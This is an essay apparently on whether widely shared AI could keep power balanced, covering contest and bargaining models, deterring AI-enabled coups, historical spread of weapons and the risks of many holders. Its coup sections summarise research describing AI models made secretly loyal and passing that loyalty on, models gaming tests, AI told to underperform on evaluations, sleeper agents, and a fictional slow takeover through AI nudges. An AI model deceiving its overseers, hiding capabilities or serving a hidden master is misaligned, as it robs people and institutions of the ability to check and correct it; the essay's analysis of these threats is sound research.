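The number *m* measures how much strength matters compared with luck, the facts and everything else. If the opponent is three times as strong, the weaker side wins 43 per cent of the time when *m* is ¼, 25 per cent when *m* is 1, and less than 4 per cent when *m* is 3. People who disagree about whether a lagging AI is good enough often seem to assume different values of *m*. I know of no good measurement of *m* for activities such as tax appeals or public consultations.

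| Activity | What decides success | Is an AI six months behind good enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Filling in a court or benefits form | Rules that are the same for every applicant | Yes, if it is reliable |
| Learning algebra or a language | The difficulty of the subject | Yes |
| Checking a bill or a calculation | Whether there is a mistake to find | Usually |
| Arguing a disputed court case | The law, the facts and the other side's arguments | Often, if the case is strong |
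| Haggling | Each side's alternatives, then its skill | Yes, but at a price |
| Protecting a computer | Whether someone fixes a flaw before an attacker uses it | Against known attacks, but less so against new ones |
| Trading shares for a quick profit | Who spots the opportunity first | Rarely |

An activity that isn't usually a contest can become one. Learning becomes a contest when a hundred students want the same ten university places. Checking a claim is easy when the error is in an invoice's arithmetic, but much harder when someone has used a better AI to fabricate the evidence.

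In cyber conflict, it matters a lot who has the better model, because an attacker with a better one may find a flaw that the defender's model misses. But Ben also has protection beyond his own AI, because software companies with access to the best closed models can find flaws and send him the fixes. AISI regards the time it takes open models to catch up as time for defenders to do this. The fixes protect him from criminals with open-weight models. They help less against a government that also has the best models, particularly if it can stop companies from fixing the flaws it wants to use.

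In financial markets, Ben would probably lose money trading against a bank's AI. He can avoid competing with it by buying a fund that holds the whole market, and he doesn't need an AI to do that.

Rules can also reduce the advantage of having the better AI. A shop with fixed prices charges Anna the same whatever agent she sends. A court that limits each side to ten pages prevents a company from using a thousand agents to send Ben more documents than he can handle. Such rules may help people with mediocre AI more than a slightly better model would, and they cost less, though they work only where somebody enforces them.

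### A weak negotiator with a good fallback

The earlier bargaining model assumed that the two sides split the gain from cooperation equally. A better negotiator might get more than half. If the citizens' fraction of the gain is *k*, their share becomes

citizens' share = *C* + *k* × (*S* − *R* − *C*)

where *S* is what the two sides produce together, and *R* and *C* are what the ruler and the citizens would get alone.

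In the earlier case where citizens could run the machines that the ruler needed, their fallback was 20 and the ruler's was 70. Cooperation added 10, and an equal split of that gain gave citizens 25. If the ruler's better AI cuts their share of the gain from 50 to 40 per cent, they get 24. Without any machines, they would get only 2.5 even if they negotiated as well as the ruler.

On these numbers, citizens lose far more from having nothing to fall back on than from having the weaker negotiator. That supports giving people machines they control, even if the AI on them is months out of date. But having the weaker negotiator does more harm when there is more to divide. In the example from before automation, cooperation added 70, so citizens would have lost 7 from the same drop in their share from 50 to 40 per cent.

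A better AI could also change the fallbacks. *R* rises if the ruler's systems can quickly replace the citizens' machines, and *C* falls if citizens' older models make them uncompetitive with everyone they might trade with. The calculation assumes that the ruler has to bargain for the machines and can't use its better AI to take them.

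## Could widely held AI deter a seizure of power?

A general, a president or the head of an AI company might decide that taking over the state is easier than bargaining with its citizens. One citizen could not stop such a person alone. The hope is that millions of people with their own AI could, and that anyone tempted to seize power would know this and not try.

### What deterrence needs

Deterrence prevents an act by making the actor expect to lose more than they gain from it. According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *JDN 1/19* (2019), a guide for military planners, the defender must be able to hurt the opponent or make the attack fail, be willing to do so, and communicate both. All of this requires understanding the opponent, because a threat that frightens one person may not bother another.

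*Refining MAIM*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay on how states might deter one another from building dangerous AI, adds some conditions. There must be a red line, a recognisable event that triggers the response. The opponent must be unable to get what they want without crossing it, and the defender must be able to see them cross it. The threatened response must also harm the opponent more than they would gain by crossing the line.

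Deterrence can work by denial, which persuades an attacker that he would fail, or by punishment, which persuades him that he would suffer afterwards even if he succeeded. The Royal Australian Navy's *Deterrence by Denial* (2025) dates this distinction to 1960. Citizens would deter a general by denial if they could keep him from ever controlling the country, and by punishment if they could only make it miserable to run once he controlled it.

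### Millions of people with a threat to make

Citizens with AI could obstruct a seizure of power in several ways. They could withdraw compute that the economy uses, keep people communicating when the government shuts down the usual channels, trace where the plotters' money goes, and help officials who refuse orders. But they could do these things only on machines that work without the plotters' permission.

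Owners' willingness to resist is a bigger problem. Suppose that ten million people own machines, that one of them, Ben, would pay $50,000 to keep his country free, and that by joining the resistance he raises its chance of success by one in ten million. Joining is then worth half a cent to him, and he could lose his computer or his freedom. If all the owners reason this way, each leaves the risk to others, and the machines do little to deter a plotter who knows this.

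People do resist dictators, so they evidently don't all reason this way. The danger to each of them also falls as more join. If the police can seize 10,000 machines in a week, they can reach half of 20,000 resisters, but only one in 500 if there are five million. Many people who would never go first will join a crowd. The political scientist Barry Weingast models restraining rulers as a coordination problem of this kind in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), one that citizens struggle to solve without something to organise them. He concludes that democracy is stable only when officials find it in their own interest to respect its limits on their power.

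AI agents might help people to coordinate. Someone who leases out a computer could instruct his agent to stop leasing it out once three million other owners had pledged to do the same and the supreme court had declared the government unlawful. He would not have to take the risk alone, and a plotter could see in advance how many owners had pledged. But the plotter could use a list of pledges to find people to arrest, so it would be safer to publish only the total, in a form that the plotter had reason to believe. An automatic strike could also start when no one had seized power. For example, a hacker who faked the court's ruling might shut down much of the country's computing.

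All those people also need a trigger that they would recognise on the same day. Cancelling an election would probably be clear enough, but postponing one for six weeks after a flood might not be, and a careful plotter will prefer ambiguous steps like the postponement. *Refining MAIM* calls this "salami slicing", which means making progress in steps too small to justify a response.

Finally, the plotter has to know the threat is real. Armies hold exercises partly to show opponents what they can do. Citizens could also hold drills, for example by withdrawing their compute for an hour each year, but a plotter would learn from the drill which regions to watch. Nobody would know for certain whether the drills worked. The UK Ministry of Defence concedes that nobody has found a way to measure deterrence, because something other than deterrence may explain why an attack never came.

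### Coups depend on what people expect

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar wrote Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a detailed study of how AI could help a small group seize power. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson explains how plotters do this without AI. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that a military coup is mainly a contest over expectations. Soldiers don't want to fight their colleagues and want to be on the winning side, so plotters try to convince everyone that the coup has already succeeded.

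Coup plotters seize the radio station and announce that the senior generals support them. Sometimes they call the commanders to a meeting, tell them that everyone in the room has agreed to the coup, and wait for someone to object. Each commander who stays silent makes it more dangerous for the next one to speak. A tenth of the army can beat a much larger part that prefers the old government, as long as the soldiers in the larger part don't know how many of them there are.

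Widely held AI could be very useful here, even if it was much weaker than the plotters' AI. If it helped soldiers and citizens find out within minutes that half of the named generals had not agreed to anything, the bluff might fail. They would need communications the plotters didn't control and a way to tell a real general from a fake one, since the plotters could flood the same channels with forged messages.

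It also matters that people use different AIs. In one of Forethought's scenarios, most of a country's officers rely on a single AI adviser because it is better than its rivals. The plotters hack it and use it to tell every officer at once that the coup has broad support and is already over. Officers who used several unrelated models would have got conflicting answers, which might have made them wait.

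### Loyal machines, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few of them were in mature democracies, where soldiers expect one another to obey the law. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar think that AI could remove this protection once it surpasses human experts at skills such as strategy, hacking and weapons design, and can control robots that replace soldiers. They describe three dangers, and sharing AI capabilities helps with some much more than others.

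Widely held AI would most directly address the danger of exclusive access. The people who run an AI company or a government project might keep the strongest AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. Many employees now have access during that time, but if AI took over AI research, a few executives might be the only people with access. They could even hide the AI's abilities by telling it to do badly on tests. If everyone else had similar AI, it would be much harder for the small group to seize power, because others could anticipate its plans and oppose them.

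Forethought's paper proposes sharing only some AI capabilities widely. Strategic ability would go to many people, but the ability to hack would go first to those who protect critical systems. Auditors and employees would get access to AI that can do AI research, so that outsiders could understand what the leading company was building. Weapons design would be kept from the public and supervised by several government bodies. Under this plan, Anna's AI could help her understand a plotter's moves but not build anything to match the plotter's weapons. Much of the protection would come from sharing AI with institutions that check power rather than with citizens.

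Hidden loyalties are harder to deal with. The head of an AI company could tell its AI to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to one person, and each generation could pass that loyalty on to the next. Years later, an army might buy robots that those models had designed. The army would test the robots carefully, but the models could have put great effort into making sure they passed. Researchers have already built simple "sleeper agents", models that hide their aims until they can act on them.

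Sharing capabilities helps to detect such loyalties because it lets more people look for them with good AI. An auditor with much weaker AI than the company may miss what the company's AI has hidden. But Ben can examine only models whose weights he can download, and the download does not include the training data or the code behind the model. Forethought wants auditors to see the training data, the inside of the model and ideally the code.

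Sharing AI capabilities could also make a seizure of power easier. If most citizens ran the same model and it was secretly loyal to its maker, the maker could order citizens' AI systems to fight on its side or to do nothing during the takeover. A country that relied on citizens' AI for protection would need them to run models from several independent developers.

Sharing AI capabilities helps least against AI workforces that are openly loyal to a leader. A president might insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, and in a crisis the army might accept this to get the robots quickly. Davidson thinks this could be entirely legal in the United States today. Better information would not help Anna much, because the robots' loyalty would already be public and knowing about it would not enable her to make them disobey.

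Strikes would not help much either if AI could replace the strikers. Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that eventually returned the country to more democratic rule because discontent was so widespread. That government needed the cooperation of people outside the army to run the country, and a ruler with enough capable machines might not. Citizens who owned machines that the ruler needed could still withhold them, but only until the ruler used robots to seize them.

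Citizens can do more about this before the army buys the robots. Forethought's proposals include buying from several suppliers, ensuring that nobody commands enough robots for a coup, and fitting each one with a remote off-switch that does not rely on the AI's own judgement. The rules would have to cover nearly the whole force. Davidson estimates that a plotter might need only 10 per cent of an army's AI systems to be secretly loyal if the other 90 per cent were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

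### When there is no moment to resist

A small group could also come to control a country without staging a coup. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* (2025) gives a fictional example. In 2029 an American company called Apex AI builds AI that can do AI research as well as human scientists. The government, worried about China, puts all American AI development under a nine-member council. Apex gets three of the seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers.

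By 2032 AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president proposes to block Apex's merger with a rival, Paradox, which would give the merged company 60 per cent of the compute used for American AI. The council's economic models predict that blocking it would lead to economic collapse and let China overtake the United States, and the president's proposal is quietly dropped. Ordinary people have their own AI advisers, mostly older versions of Apex's or Paradox's models, which give persuasive arguments for the merger when asked about it.

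By 2035 the executives could take over openly, but they don't need to, because their AI gets them what they want through "thousands of subtle nudges". It drafts most of the council's proposals, evaluates the options and selects the information the other members see.

It is hard to say when Ben's agent should have joined a strike, because each step was lawful and had a plausible justification. The executives got what they wanted without crossing any obvious line, so deterrence would have failed even if citizens had owned powerful machines and been willing to use them.

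The people in this story all have AI, but it comes from the companies they need to watch. An independent open-weight model might have given Ben a different view of the merger, but it might have missed the bias in the council's advice, because in Hadshar's story only the most advanced models could have found it. Citizens might do better to agree on clear limits early, such as a cap on any one company's share of compute or a ban on companies advising the government about their own mergers. Officials could enforce such limits long before anyone needed to threaten a strike.

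Researchers disagree about how likely this kind of slow takeover is compared with a sudden one. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that she puts more weight than Davidson does on wealth and on people's ability to understand what is happening, though both worry about all of these. She also accepts that this concentration of power may never happen, because AI may not improve fast enough for one company to get far ahead, and competition may keep giving the public better models.

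### Releasing every improvement to everyone

Sharing AI once would not keep power balanced for long, because somebody would soon build a better one. In August 2026 Michael Dickens, who writes the newsletter Philosophical Multicore, sketched a plan to share it repeatedly. Everyone would first get a personal AI that was smart but not superintelligent. Developers would then build a slightly better AI, still too weak to defeat all the existing ones combined, and give it to everyone before starting on the next.

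A developer who withheld the new version would expect to lose the resulting conflict with everyone else, so the plan does not rely on developers' generosity. This is deterrence by denial, with a clearer trigger than most, since people would know that a new version existed and that they hadn't received it.

Dickens gives the gradual approach perhaps a 1 to 10 per cent chance of working, and doubts it would help if AI made attacking much easier than defending. He would prefer an international pause on advanced AI. His earlier essay, *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, explains some of the difficulties. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far more capable than any human.) The best models need more expensive hardware with each generation, so it is hard to give them to everyone, and developers have strong reasons not to. Companies are also trying to automate AI research,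 which could make AI advance in a few very large steps rather than many small ones.

To keep the steps small, countries would need a treaty, a way to monitor chips, and probably a way to shut down the data centres of anyone who cheated. Dickens points out that a pause would need much the same measures, so the two would be about equally hard to enforce. The shutdown system would also create a new danger, because whoever controlled it could switch off everyone else's AI and keep their own running.

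Another essay, *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, doubts that widely shared AI could be both strong enough to balance the leader's and too weak to enable a takeover if someone misused it to build superweapons or better AI. The essay accepts that sharing AI that can't yet build either might well improve matters.

Some readers of Dickens's earlier essay on LessWrong thought he was too pessimistic about the leader. One pointed out that Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that built the atomic bomb, did not use it to take over the United States, and that when Anthropic's AI became good at finding flaws in software, the company started a project to fix them instead of using them to steal money. These are fair reminders that most people with a dangerous advantage don't try to seize power. But Oppenheimer would have needed soldiers and pilots to use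 the bomb, whereas a leader with a loyal AI workforce might need nobody's help.

### How big a lead could everyone else resist?

A simple calculation shows what Dickens's plan requires. Suppose that the leader controls a share *s* of all compute, and that each unit of it is *q* times as effective as other people's because the leader has better AI. Of the compute that the leader does not control, a fraction *p* acts together against them. The leader prevails if

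*q* × *s* > *p* × (1 − *s*)

If the leader has 20 per cent of the compute and its AI is twice as good as everyone else's, the others need 40 per cent of the compute to match it. They control 80 per cent, so the holders of half of that have to act together. If the leader's AI is four times as good, all of them have to.

| Leader's share of compute | AI equally good | Twice as good | Four times as good | Eight times as good |
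|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 11% | 21% | 42% |
| 10% | 11% | 22% | 44% | 89% |
| 20% | 25% | 50% | 100% | Not even all |
| 40% | 67% | Not even all | Not even all | Not even all |

*How much of the remaining compute must act together to match the leader*

Dickens's condition that a new AI must not defeat all the others combined assumes that all the others would be used against it (*p* = 1), which is unrealistic. If only a tenth of the remaining compute were used against a leader whose AI was twice as good, the leader could prevail with 5 per cent of the total. Limiting how much compute anyone controls may therefore matter as much as limiting how fast AI improves.

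In this calculation, each side's strength depends on its compute rather than its number of people. Suppose that the leader has 20 per cent of the compute and AI twice as good as everyone else's, that rival companies and governments have 76 per cent, and that ordinary citizens have 4 per cent. Matching the leader would then take 40 per cent of the compute, and citizens would supply only a tenth of that even if they all took part. Rivals could supply the rest, but they might prefer to make a deal with the leader. To match the leader without rivals, citizens would need ten times as much compute as they have.

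The formula also gives a rough idea of how quickly developers would have to share improvements. Suppose *q* doubled every 3.6 months, as task length does on METR's tests. If a leader with 20 per cent of the compute held back its improvements, half of the remaining compute would no longer be enough after 3.6 months, and all of it would no longer be enough after a little over seven. Success in a conflict may grow faster or slower than task length, so these figures show only that developers would probably have months rather than years to share.

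A leader who kept one improvement secret could use it to make the next. If each generation was one and a half times as effective as the last, three secret generations would make the leader's AI about 3.4 times as effective as everyone else's. Matching a leader with 20 per cent of the compute would then take 84 per cent of the remaining compute. After a fourth generation, everyone else combined could not match the leader. They would therefore have to discover the secret and organise a response before that generation was ready.

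The calculation leaves out some important things, and most of them favour the leader:

- **Physical force.** A leader with police or robots can take other people's machines. If the leader starts with 20 per cent of the compute and seizes a quarter of everyone else's, the leader's share rises to 40 per cent. With AI twice as good, the leader would then beat all the others combined, when half of them could have matched the leader the day before.
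- **Surprise.** The leader chooses when to start. Millions of people might eventually agree to resist, but on the first morning *p* could be close to zero.
- **Hostage infrastructure.** If the leader's AI runs the power grid and the hospitals, people may be unable to attack it without hurting themselves, and the leader can threaten to cut off any town that resists.
- **Remote shut-off.** Compute counts against the leader only if the leader can't switch it off. If Anna's AI runs in the leader's data centre, it is part of the leader's share, whatever her contract says.

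The formula also assumes that many weaker systems add up to a strong one, which is doubtful when copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes.

### Making it costly without stopping it

Citizens who could not defeat a seizure of power might still deter one by making success less valuable. Suppose that a plotter values success at 100 and failure, which would mean prison, at −100. An attempt is worthwhile if its chance of success is above 50 per cent. If strikes and sabotage would destroy 40 of the 100 even after a successful coup, the chance must be above 62.5 per cent. A plotter who put the chance at 60 per cent would then be deterred, even though citizens had not made the coup more likely to fail.

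This kind of threat is much weaker when the prize is enormous. If the plotter values success at 1,000, because superintelligence might bring permanent control over everything, an attempt is worthwhile at any chance above about 9 per cent. The same 40 units of damage barely change that figure. *Refining MAIM* makes a similar argument about states, which may not give up a chance at world dominance just because rivals threaten to delay them. In the practice games its author took part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both projects but never stopped them.

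Carrying out the threat would also hurt the citizens. A strike that cuts off a usurper's electricity probably cuts off Anna's too, and once the coup has succeeded she may see little point in going without it. A plotter who thinks people will give up after a week will expect the strike to do less damage.

Even brief resistance can help if it comes early enough. A coup succeeds by convincing people that it has already won, so a few days in which courts keep sitting, payments keep going through and many people openly refuse to cooperate could show hesitant soldiers that the plotters have not won. Citizens' AI could help with all of that even if it couldn't beat the plotters' AI in a fight. But it can change the outcome only while enough of the army is made up of people who can change sides.

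## What happened when the means of force spread in the past?

People have long hoped that weapons in ordinary hands would keep rulers in check. The best-known version of this idea is in George Orwell's newspaper column *You and the Atom Bomb*, from October 1945. Orwell suggested that ages tend to be despotic when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, and that common people have a chance when it is cheap and simple. He counted tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and muskets, rifles, longbows and hand grenades as democratic ones.

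Orwell's main example was the flintlock musket, a fairly effective weapon that people could make almost anywhere. He credited it with making the American and French revolutions possible. The rifle that followed was more complex but easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and even Tibetans could fight for their independence. He thought every later development had favoured the state.

He added that a simple weapon helps the weak only "so long as there is no answer to it". He thought that an atomic bomb as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle might have ended the police state, but might also have plunged the world back into barbarism.

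The sociologist Stanislav Andreski proposed a way to measure something similar in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). His military participation ratio, which Margulies, in *Drafting restraint*, describes as the military's size relative to society, is

military participation ratio = people in military service / total population

Andreski expected societies where a larger share of the population serves as soldiers to be more equal, because rulers who need many fighters have to keep many people content. Expensive weapons tend to lower that share, since a ruler can equip fewer people with them.

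The ratio does not measure who controls the weapons. A villager who keeps a bow at home and a conscript who hands back his rifle each evening each count as one soldier, but only the villager can use his weapon without an officer's permission. Andreski knew that armies could also strengthen rulers. According to Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he thought that large armed forces made a society more hierarchical and that organised forces had a growing advantage over unarmed people.

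### Why only England used the longbow

At Halidon Hill in 1333, about 8,000 English soldiers fought about 15,000 Scots. The English archers and knights killed thousands of them and lost 14 men. English armies kept winning with the longbow for about a century, but France and Scotland still relied mainly on the crossbow, an inferior weapon.

Allen and Leeson (2015) argue in *Institutionally Constrained Technology Adoption* that French and Scottish rulers did not adopt the longbow because they feared their own subjects. The longbow was cheap and easy to make, but a ruler who adopted it had to train large numbers of people to use it, and an ambitious noble could then lead those people against him. On this account, only England was politically stable enough for its kings to take the risk.

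There is some direct evidence of such fears. The French chronicler Jean Juvénal des Ursins wrote that when commoners under Charles VI became skilled archers, the nobles worried that together the commoners would be stronger than the princes, and the king stopped the archery. But three countries are a small sample, and England was not especially stable. Henry Bolingbroke overthrew Richard II in 1399, in the middle of the century when England relied on the longbow, so English kings may have faced the same risk.

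The theory counts against the hope that governments will hand out powerful tools to protect citizens from the government. If Allen and Leeson are right, the rulers who felt safest spread the weapon, and people under less secure rulers did not get it. The danger to the king also came mainly from nobles who could organise archers, rather than from villagers acting alone. English villagers did revolt in 1381, and many had practised archery. They entered London, and Richard II promised to free the serfs. He revoked the promise within weeks, once most of the rebels had gone home.

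Rulers could also avoid relying on their subjects by hiring foreigners. *The golden age of mercenaries* (Leeson and Piano, 2021) describes how Italian city-states replaced their citizen militaries with mercenaries between the mid-thirteenth and mid-fifteenth centuries. The rulers hired these mercenaries knowing that they were notoriously treacherous.

### Mass armies and the vote

The First World War fits Orwell's rule poorly. Heavy artillery and battleships were among the most expensive weapons anyone had built, but Britain, Germany and several other countries greatly extended the vote during the war or soon after it. Their governments needed millions of people to make, move and use those weapons.

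In *Technology and the Era of the Mass Army*, Onorato, Scheve and Stasavage (2012) collected figures on the armies of 13 great powers from 1600 to 2000. The averages below cover years when those countries were at war.

| Century | Average size of army | Average share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 17th | 95,000 | 1.8% |
| 18th | 180,000 | 1.6% |
| 19th | 482,000 | 1.7% |
| 20th | 2,763,000 | 3.4% |

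The share of people serving in the great powers' armies hardly changed while the musket spread, but it doubled in the twentieth century, when tanks and bombers came into use. Onorato and colleagues attribute the increase mainly to railways. An army that lived off the land would starve if it grew too large, whereas trains could carry enough food for millions of soldiers. After 1859, when France first made major use of railways in a war, the great powers' wartime armies were about two million larger on average, and the share of people in them was 2.1 percentage points higher. There was no similar jump after the French Revolution, which historians often credit with inventing the mass army. After 1970, as missiles became accurate enough to replace many soldiers, the share fell by about two percentage points.

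Railways may not have caused the growth, since governments that expected a war might have built more of them. Onorato and colleagues reply that such governments tended to nationalise their railways but, with a few exceptions, did not lay more track. They are less confident about missiles, and the great powers have fought few wars since 1970.

The study explains the size of armies rather than the spread of the vote. *War and Endogenous Democracy* (Ticchi and Vindigni, 2008) offers a theory connecting the two. An elite can force men into an army but can't easily see how hard each one fights. To motivate them, it could promise money if they win, but this promise has the same commitment problem as in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, and the vote is again more convincing.

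In this model, the elite's concessions depend on how dangerous the foreign enemy is. If defeat would cost the elite little, it concedes nothing. If defeat would be ruinous, soldiers can believe a promise of money, because the elite will not risk losing their support before the next war. The vote is most likely to spread when the danger is between these extremes. Ticchi and Vindigni use this to explain why Prussia, and later Germany, built a welfare state without becoming democratic, while Britain and the United States extended the vote.

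Acemoglu and Robinson's explanation, that elites extended the vote because they feared revolt, fits some of the same history. So does the argument in *Democracy and International Conflict* (2016) that elites let poorer citizens vote because those citizens, who pay less of the tax for weapons, will choose to arm more heavily against rival nations. Britain's 1918 reform could support any of the three theories.

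*The Martial Origins of Democracy* (Ingesson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2018) tested the connection more broadly. It covered 1,371 country-years (one country in one year) from 1817 onwards in which some men still could not vote. Governments extended the vote to poorer men in 47 of those country-years.

| | Chance of extending the vote to more men in a year |
|---|---|
| No conscription, in peace or war | about 1.5% |
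| Conscription in peacetime | 2.3% |
| Conscription in wartime | 11.9% |

On these figures, a country with conscription had about a 40 per cent chance of extending the vote over a four-year war, against 6 per cent for one without it. Conscription did not make governments more likely to extend the vote to women, whom hardly any country conscripted. This suggests that the vote was a reward for dangerous service. If governments had been giving in to armed men, they would probably have made other democratic reforms too, especially when the soldiers came home, but Ingesson and colleagues found no such effect.

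Ingesson and colleagues also found that conscription did not protect democracies from coups. Argentina had conscripts through several coups, and Chilean conscripts helped to overthrow their elected government in 1973. Ingesson and colleagues suspect that the attitudes of professional officers matter more, and that conscripts find it hard to coordinate a refusal. French conscripts did so in 1961, when generals in Algiers rebelled against President de Gaulle. Many of the conscripts had heard de Gaulle on their transistor radios, ordering soldiers not to obey the generals.

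The link between conscription and the vote could still have another cause, because there were only 47 extensions of the vote to study and wars change many other things too. But the link held when Ingesson and colleagues controlled for lasting differences between countries, so it is better evidence than a list of hand-picked examples.

Military service has not won rights for everyone who performed it. Yagil Levy uses the term "convertibility" for a group's ability to turn the power it gains from military service into rights and other rewards in civilian life. Hundreds of thousands of Black Americans served in the First World War, but officials still kept most of those who returned to the South from voting.

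### When the state no longer needed mass armies

Britain stopped conscripting people in 1960 and the United States in 1973, but neither country took the vote away from those it no longer needed as soldiers. This gives some support to the view that democratic rights can outlast the conditions that produced them.

High taxes on the rich were less durable. Onorato and colleagues note that the mass wars of the twentieth century coincided with much more progressive taxes. Scheve and Stasavage, cited by Ingesson and colleagues, argue that governments raised these taxes to compensate soldiers for their sacrifices. America's top income tax rate rose from 15 per cent in 1916 to 77 per cent in 1918. It was still 70 per cent in 1980 but had fallen to 28 per cent by 1988.

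Governments had other reasons to cut taxes, including a belief that lower rates would help the economy grow. Still, the contrast fits Ticchi and Vindigni's idea that the vote is a more reliable promise than money. But the contrast is only a partial guide to a fully automated country, because the British and American governments still needed people to work and pay taxes after they stopped needing them to fight.

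### Guns at home

An army can take back a conscript's rifle, so privately owned guns are a closer comparison to Ben's computer. The Small Arms Survey, a research project in Geneva, estimated in 2018 that civilians owned 857 million of the world's roughly one billion firearms. If guns protected people from autocracy, as the American Founders hoped in the argument that Trammell and Ho borrow, comparisons between countries might show some sign of it.

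David Kopel, Carlisle Moody and Howard Nemerov compared gun ownership and political freedom across 59 countries in a 2008 study. The countries with the most guns per person tended to have more political freedom, as well as more wealth and less corruption. But countries with a moderate number of guns generally did no better than those with the fewest. The result for the top group is hard to interpret, because a free government is more likely to trust its citizens with guns, and a rich country such as Finland has many people who can afford to hunt.

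Individual countries don't fit a simple rule either. Japan has less than one civilian gun for every 100 people and has been a stable democracy for decades. Yemen has about 53, one of the highest rates in the world, and has been in a civil war since 2014. Guns were common in Iraqi homes under Saddam Hussein, who ruled for 24 years until a foreign army removed him.

The evidence that cheap weapons make civil war more likely is a little stronger. In a 2007 World Bank paper, *Weaponomics*, Phillip Killicoat collected prices of Kalashnikov rifles around the world and found that lower prices were associated with a higher risk of civil war, even after he controlled for other causes. Such data are patchy, and black-market prices may reflect a coming conflict as well as contribute to it.

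Albania shows what can happen when weapons spread suddenly. In early 1997, fraudulent investment schemes collapsed and wiped out many families' savings. Crowds looted more than half a million weapons from army depots, in a country of about three million people. The uprising brought down the government when President Sali Berisha's party lost an early election that summer and he resigned. But about 2,000 people died, many in feuds and gang violence, and smugglers took some of the guns to Kosovo, where a war began the next year. It isn't clear that Berisha fell because the crowds were armed, since many soldiers had already deserted rather than fight.

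### Campaigns without guns

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan's *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) suggests that such desertions often matter more than weapons. The book compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, drive out an occupier or break away from a country. Non-violent campaigns succeeded 53 per cent of the time, and violent ones 26 per cent.

Chenoweth and Stephan counted a campaign as a success only if it achieved its whole aim within a year of its peak and had a discernible effect on the outcome. They classified each campaign by its main method, so some of the "non-violent" ones included riots. This may matter a good deal, because Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley found in 2018 that riots made political liberalisation more likely in a sample of 103 non-democracies. Kadivar and Ketchley argue that unarmed people who throw stones or burn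 police stations fit neither of the usual categories.

The comparison might also leave out peaceful movements that the police crushed before anyone outside the country noticed them. If researchers overlooked 50 failures for every 100 non-violent campaigns in the data, the success rate would be 53 out of 150, or about 35 per cent. They would have to overlook more than 100 for the rate to fall to the violent campaigns' 26 per cent. The data also omit some failed violent campaigns, since an armed rebellion generally had to cause 1,000 battle deaths to be included.

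People may take up arms mainly where peaceful protest is hopeless, and this is harder to rule out. Non-violent campaigns still did better when Chenoweth and Stephan adjusted statistically for differences such as how repressive the government was, but such adjustments can't account for everything the campaigners knew about their chances.

Chenoweth and Stephan attribute the difference largely to the number of people who took part. The average non-violent campaign had about 200,000 active members, roughly four times as many as the average violent one, because old people, parents with young children and people who would never shoot anyone could all join. A large and varied crowd is more likely to include the soldiers' own relatives and neighbours. Soldiers who are being shot at also have a strong reason to stay with their unit. Non-violent campaigns were much more likely to win when security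 forces defected.

In the Philippines in 1986, crowds surrounded the bases of soldiers who had rebelled against Ferdinand Marcos. The troops Marcos sent to attack the rebels refused to drive through the crowds, more units changed sides, and he fled within days. But a few refusals are not always enough. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in and around Tiananmen Square. The government removed and later imprisoned him, and found other commanders who would obey.

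Non-violent campaigns have become less successful since the period the book covers. In a 2020 article, *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, Chenoweth reported that 65 per cent succeeded in the 1990s but fewer than 34 per cent after 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, succeeding 8 per cent of the time after 2010, so the decline is not a reason to use violence instead.

Chenoweth thinks smaller campaigns are part of the explanation. At its peak, the average campaign involved 2.7 per cent of the population in the 1990s and 1.3 per cent after 2010. Organisers also relied more on street demonstrations and less on strikes, even though strikes put more economic pressure on a government. Social media helped organisers gather a crowd quickly without first building an organisation that could negotiate or survive arrests, and it also helped governments watch them. People who expect AI agents to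 organise their neighbours could run into the same problems.

### An army without conscripts

Chenoweth had found that no campaign failed once 3.5 per cent of the population took part at its peak. Bahrain's 2011 uprising became one of the few exceptions. Most of the protesters were Shia, while the royal family is Sunni and had recruited many of its police and soldiers from Sunni communities abroad. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates also sent forces, and few of these foreign recruits and troops had relatives in the crowd.

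Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups describes military robots as a danger for a similar reason. A ruler who hires foreign soldiers still has to pay and trust them, and the Italian cities often regretted hiring them. If robots obeyed reliably, a ruler would have neither problem, and large crowds would lose one of their best ways of winning.

A rough balance might also not last as long with AI as with muskets. Rebels in the eighteenth century could fight with much the same weapon for decades, because having a musket did not help anyone design a better one. AI can help build its successor, which is why Dickens's plan depends on developers sharing every improvement.

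## What are the security costs of spreading powerful AI?

The most obvious danger of giving everyone powerful AI is that a few people might misuse it. Someone who looted a rifle from an Albanian depot in 1997 could kill a few people with it, but a sufficiently powerful AI might let its holder kill many more. Spreading AI could also make it harder to stop a system that escapes its owner's control, and could draw more countries and companies into a race for the strongest AI. Ben's bookkeeping does none of this harm, but the model he uses for it may also be capable of harmful tasks.

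### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose that everyone who holds some AI capability has a chance *p* of causing a catastrophe with it in any one year. If *N* people hold it and each acts independently, then

chance of at least one catastrophe in a year = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

The table shows the result if *p* is one in ten million.

| Holders | Chance in one year | Chance in ten years |
|---|---|---|
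| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 1% | 10% |
| 1 million | 10% | 63% |
| 10 million | 63% | over 99.99% |

Nobody has measured *p*, and one in ten million is only an example. For ten million holders to be as safe as a thousand at that rate, each would have to be trustworthy enough to have a yearly *p* of one in 100 billion.

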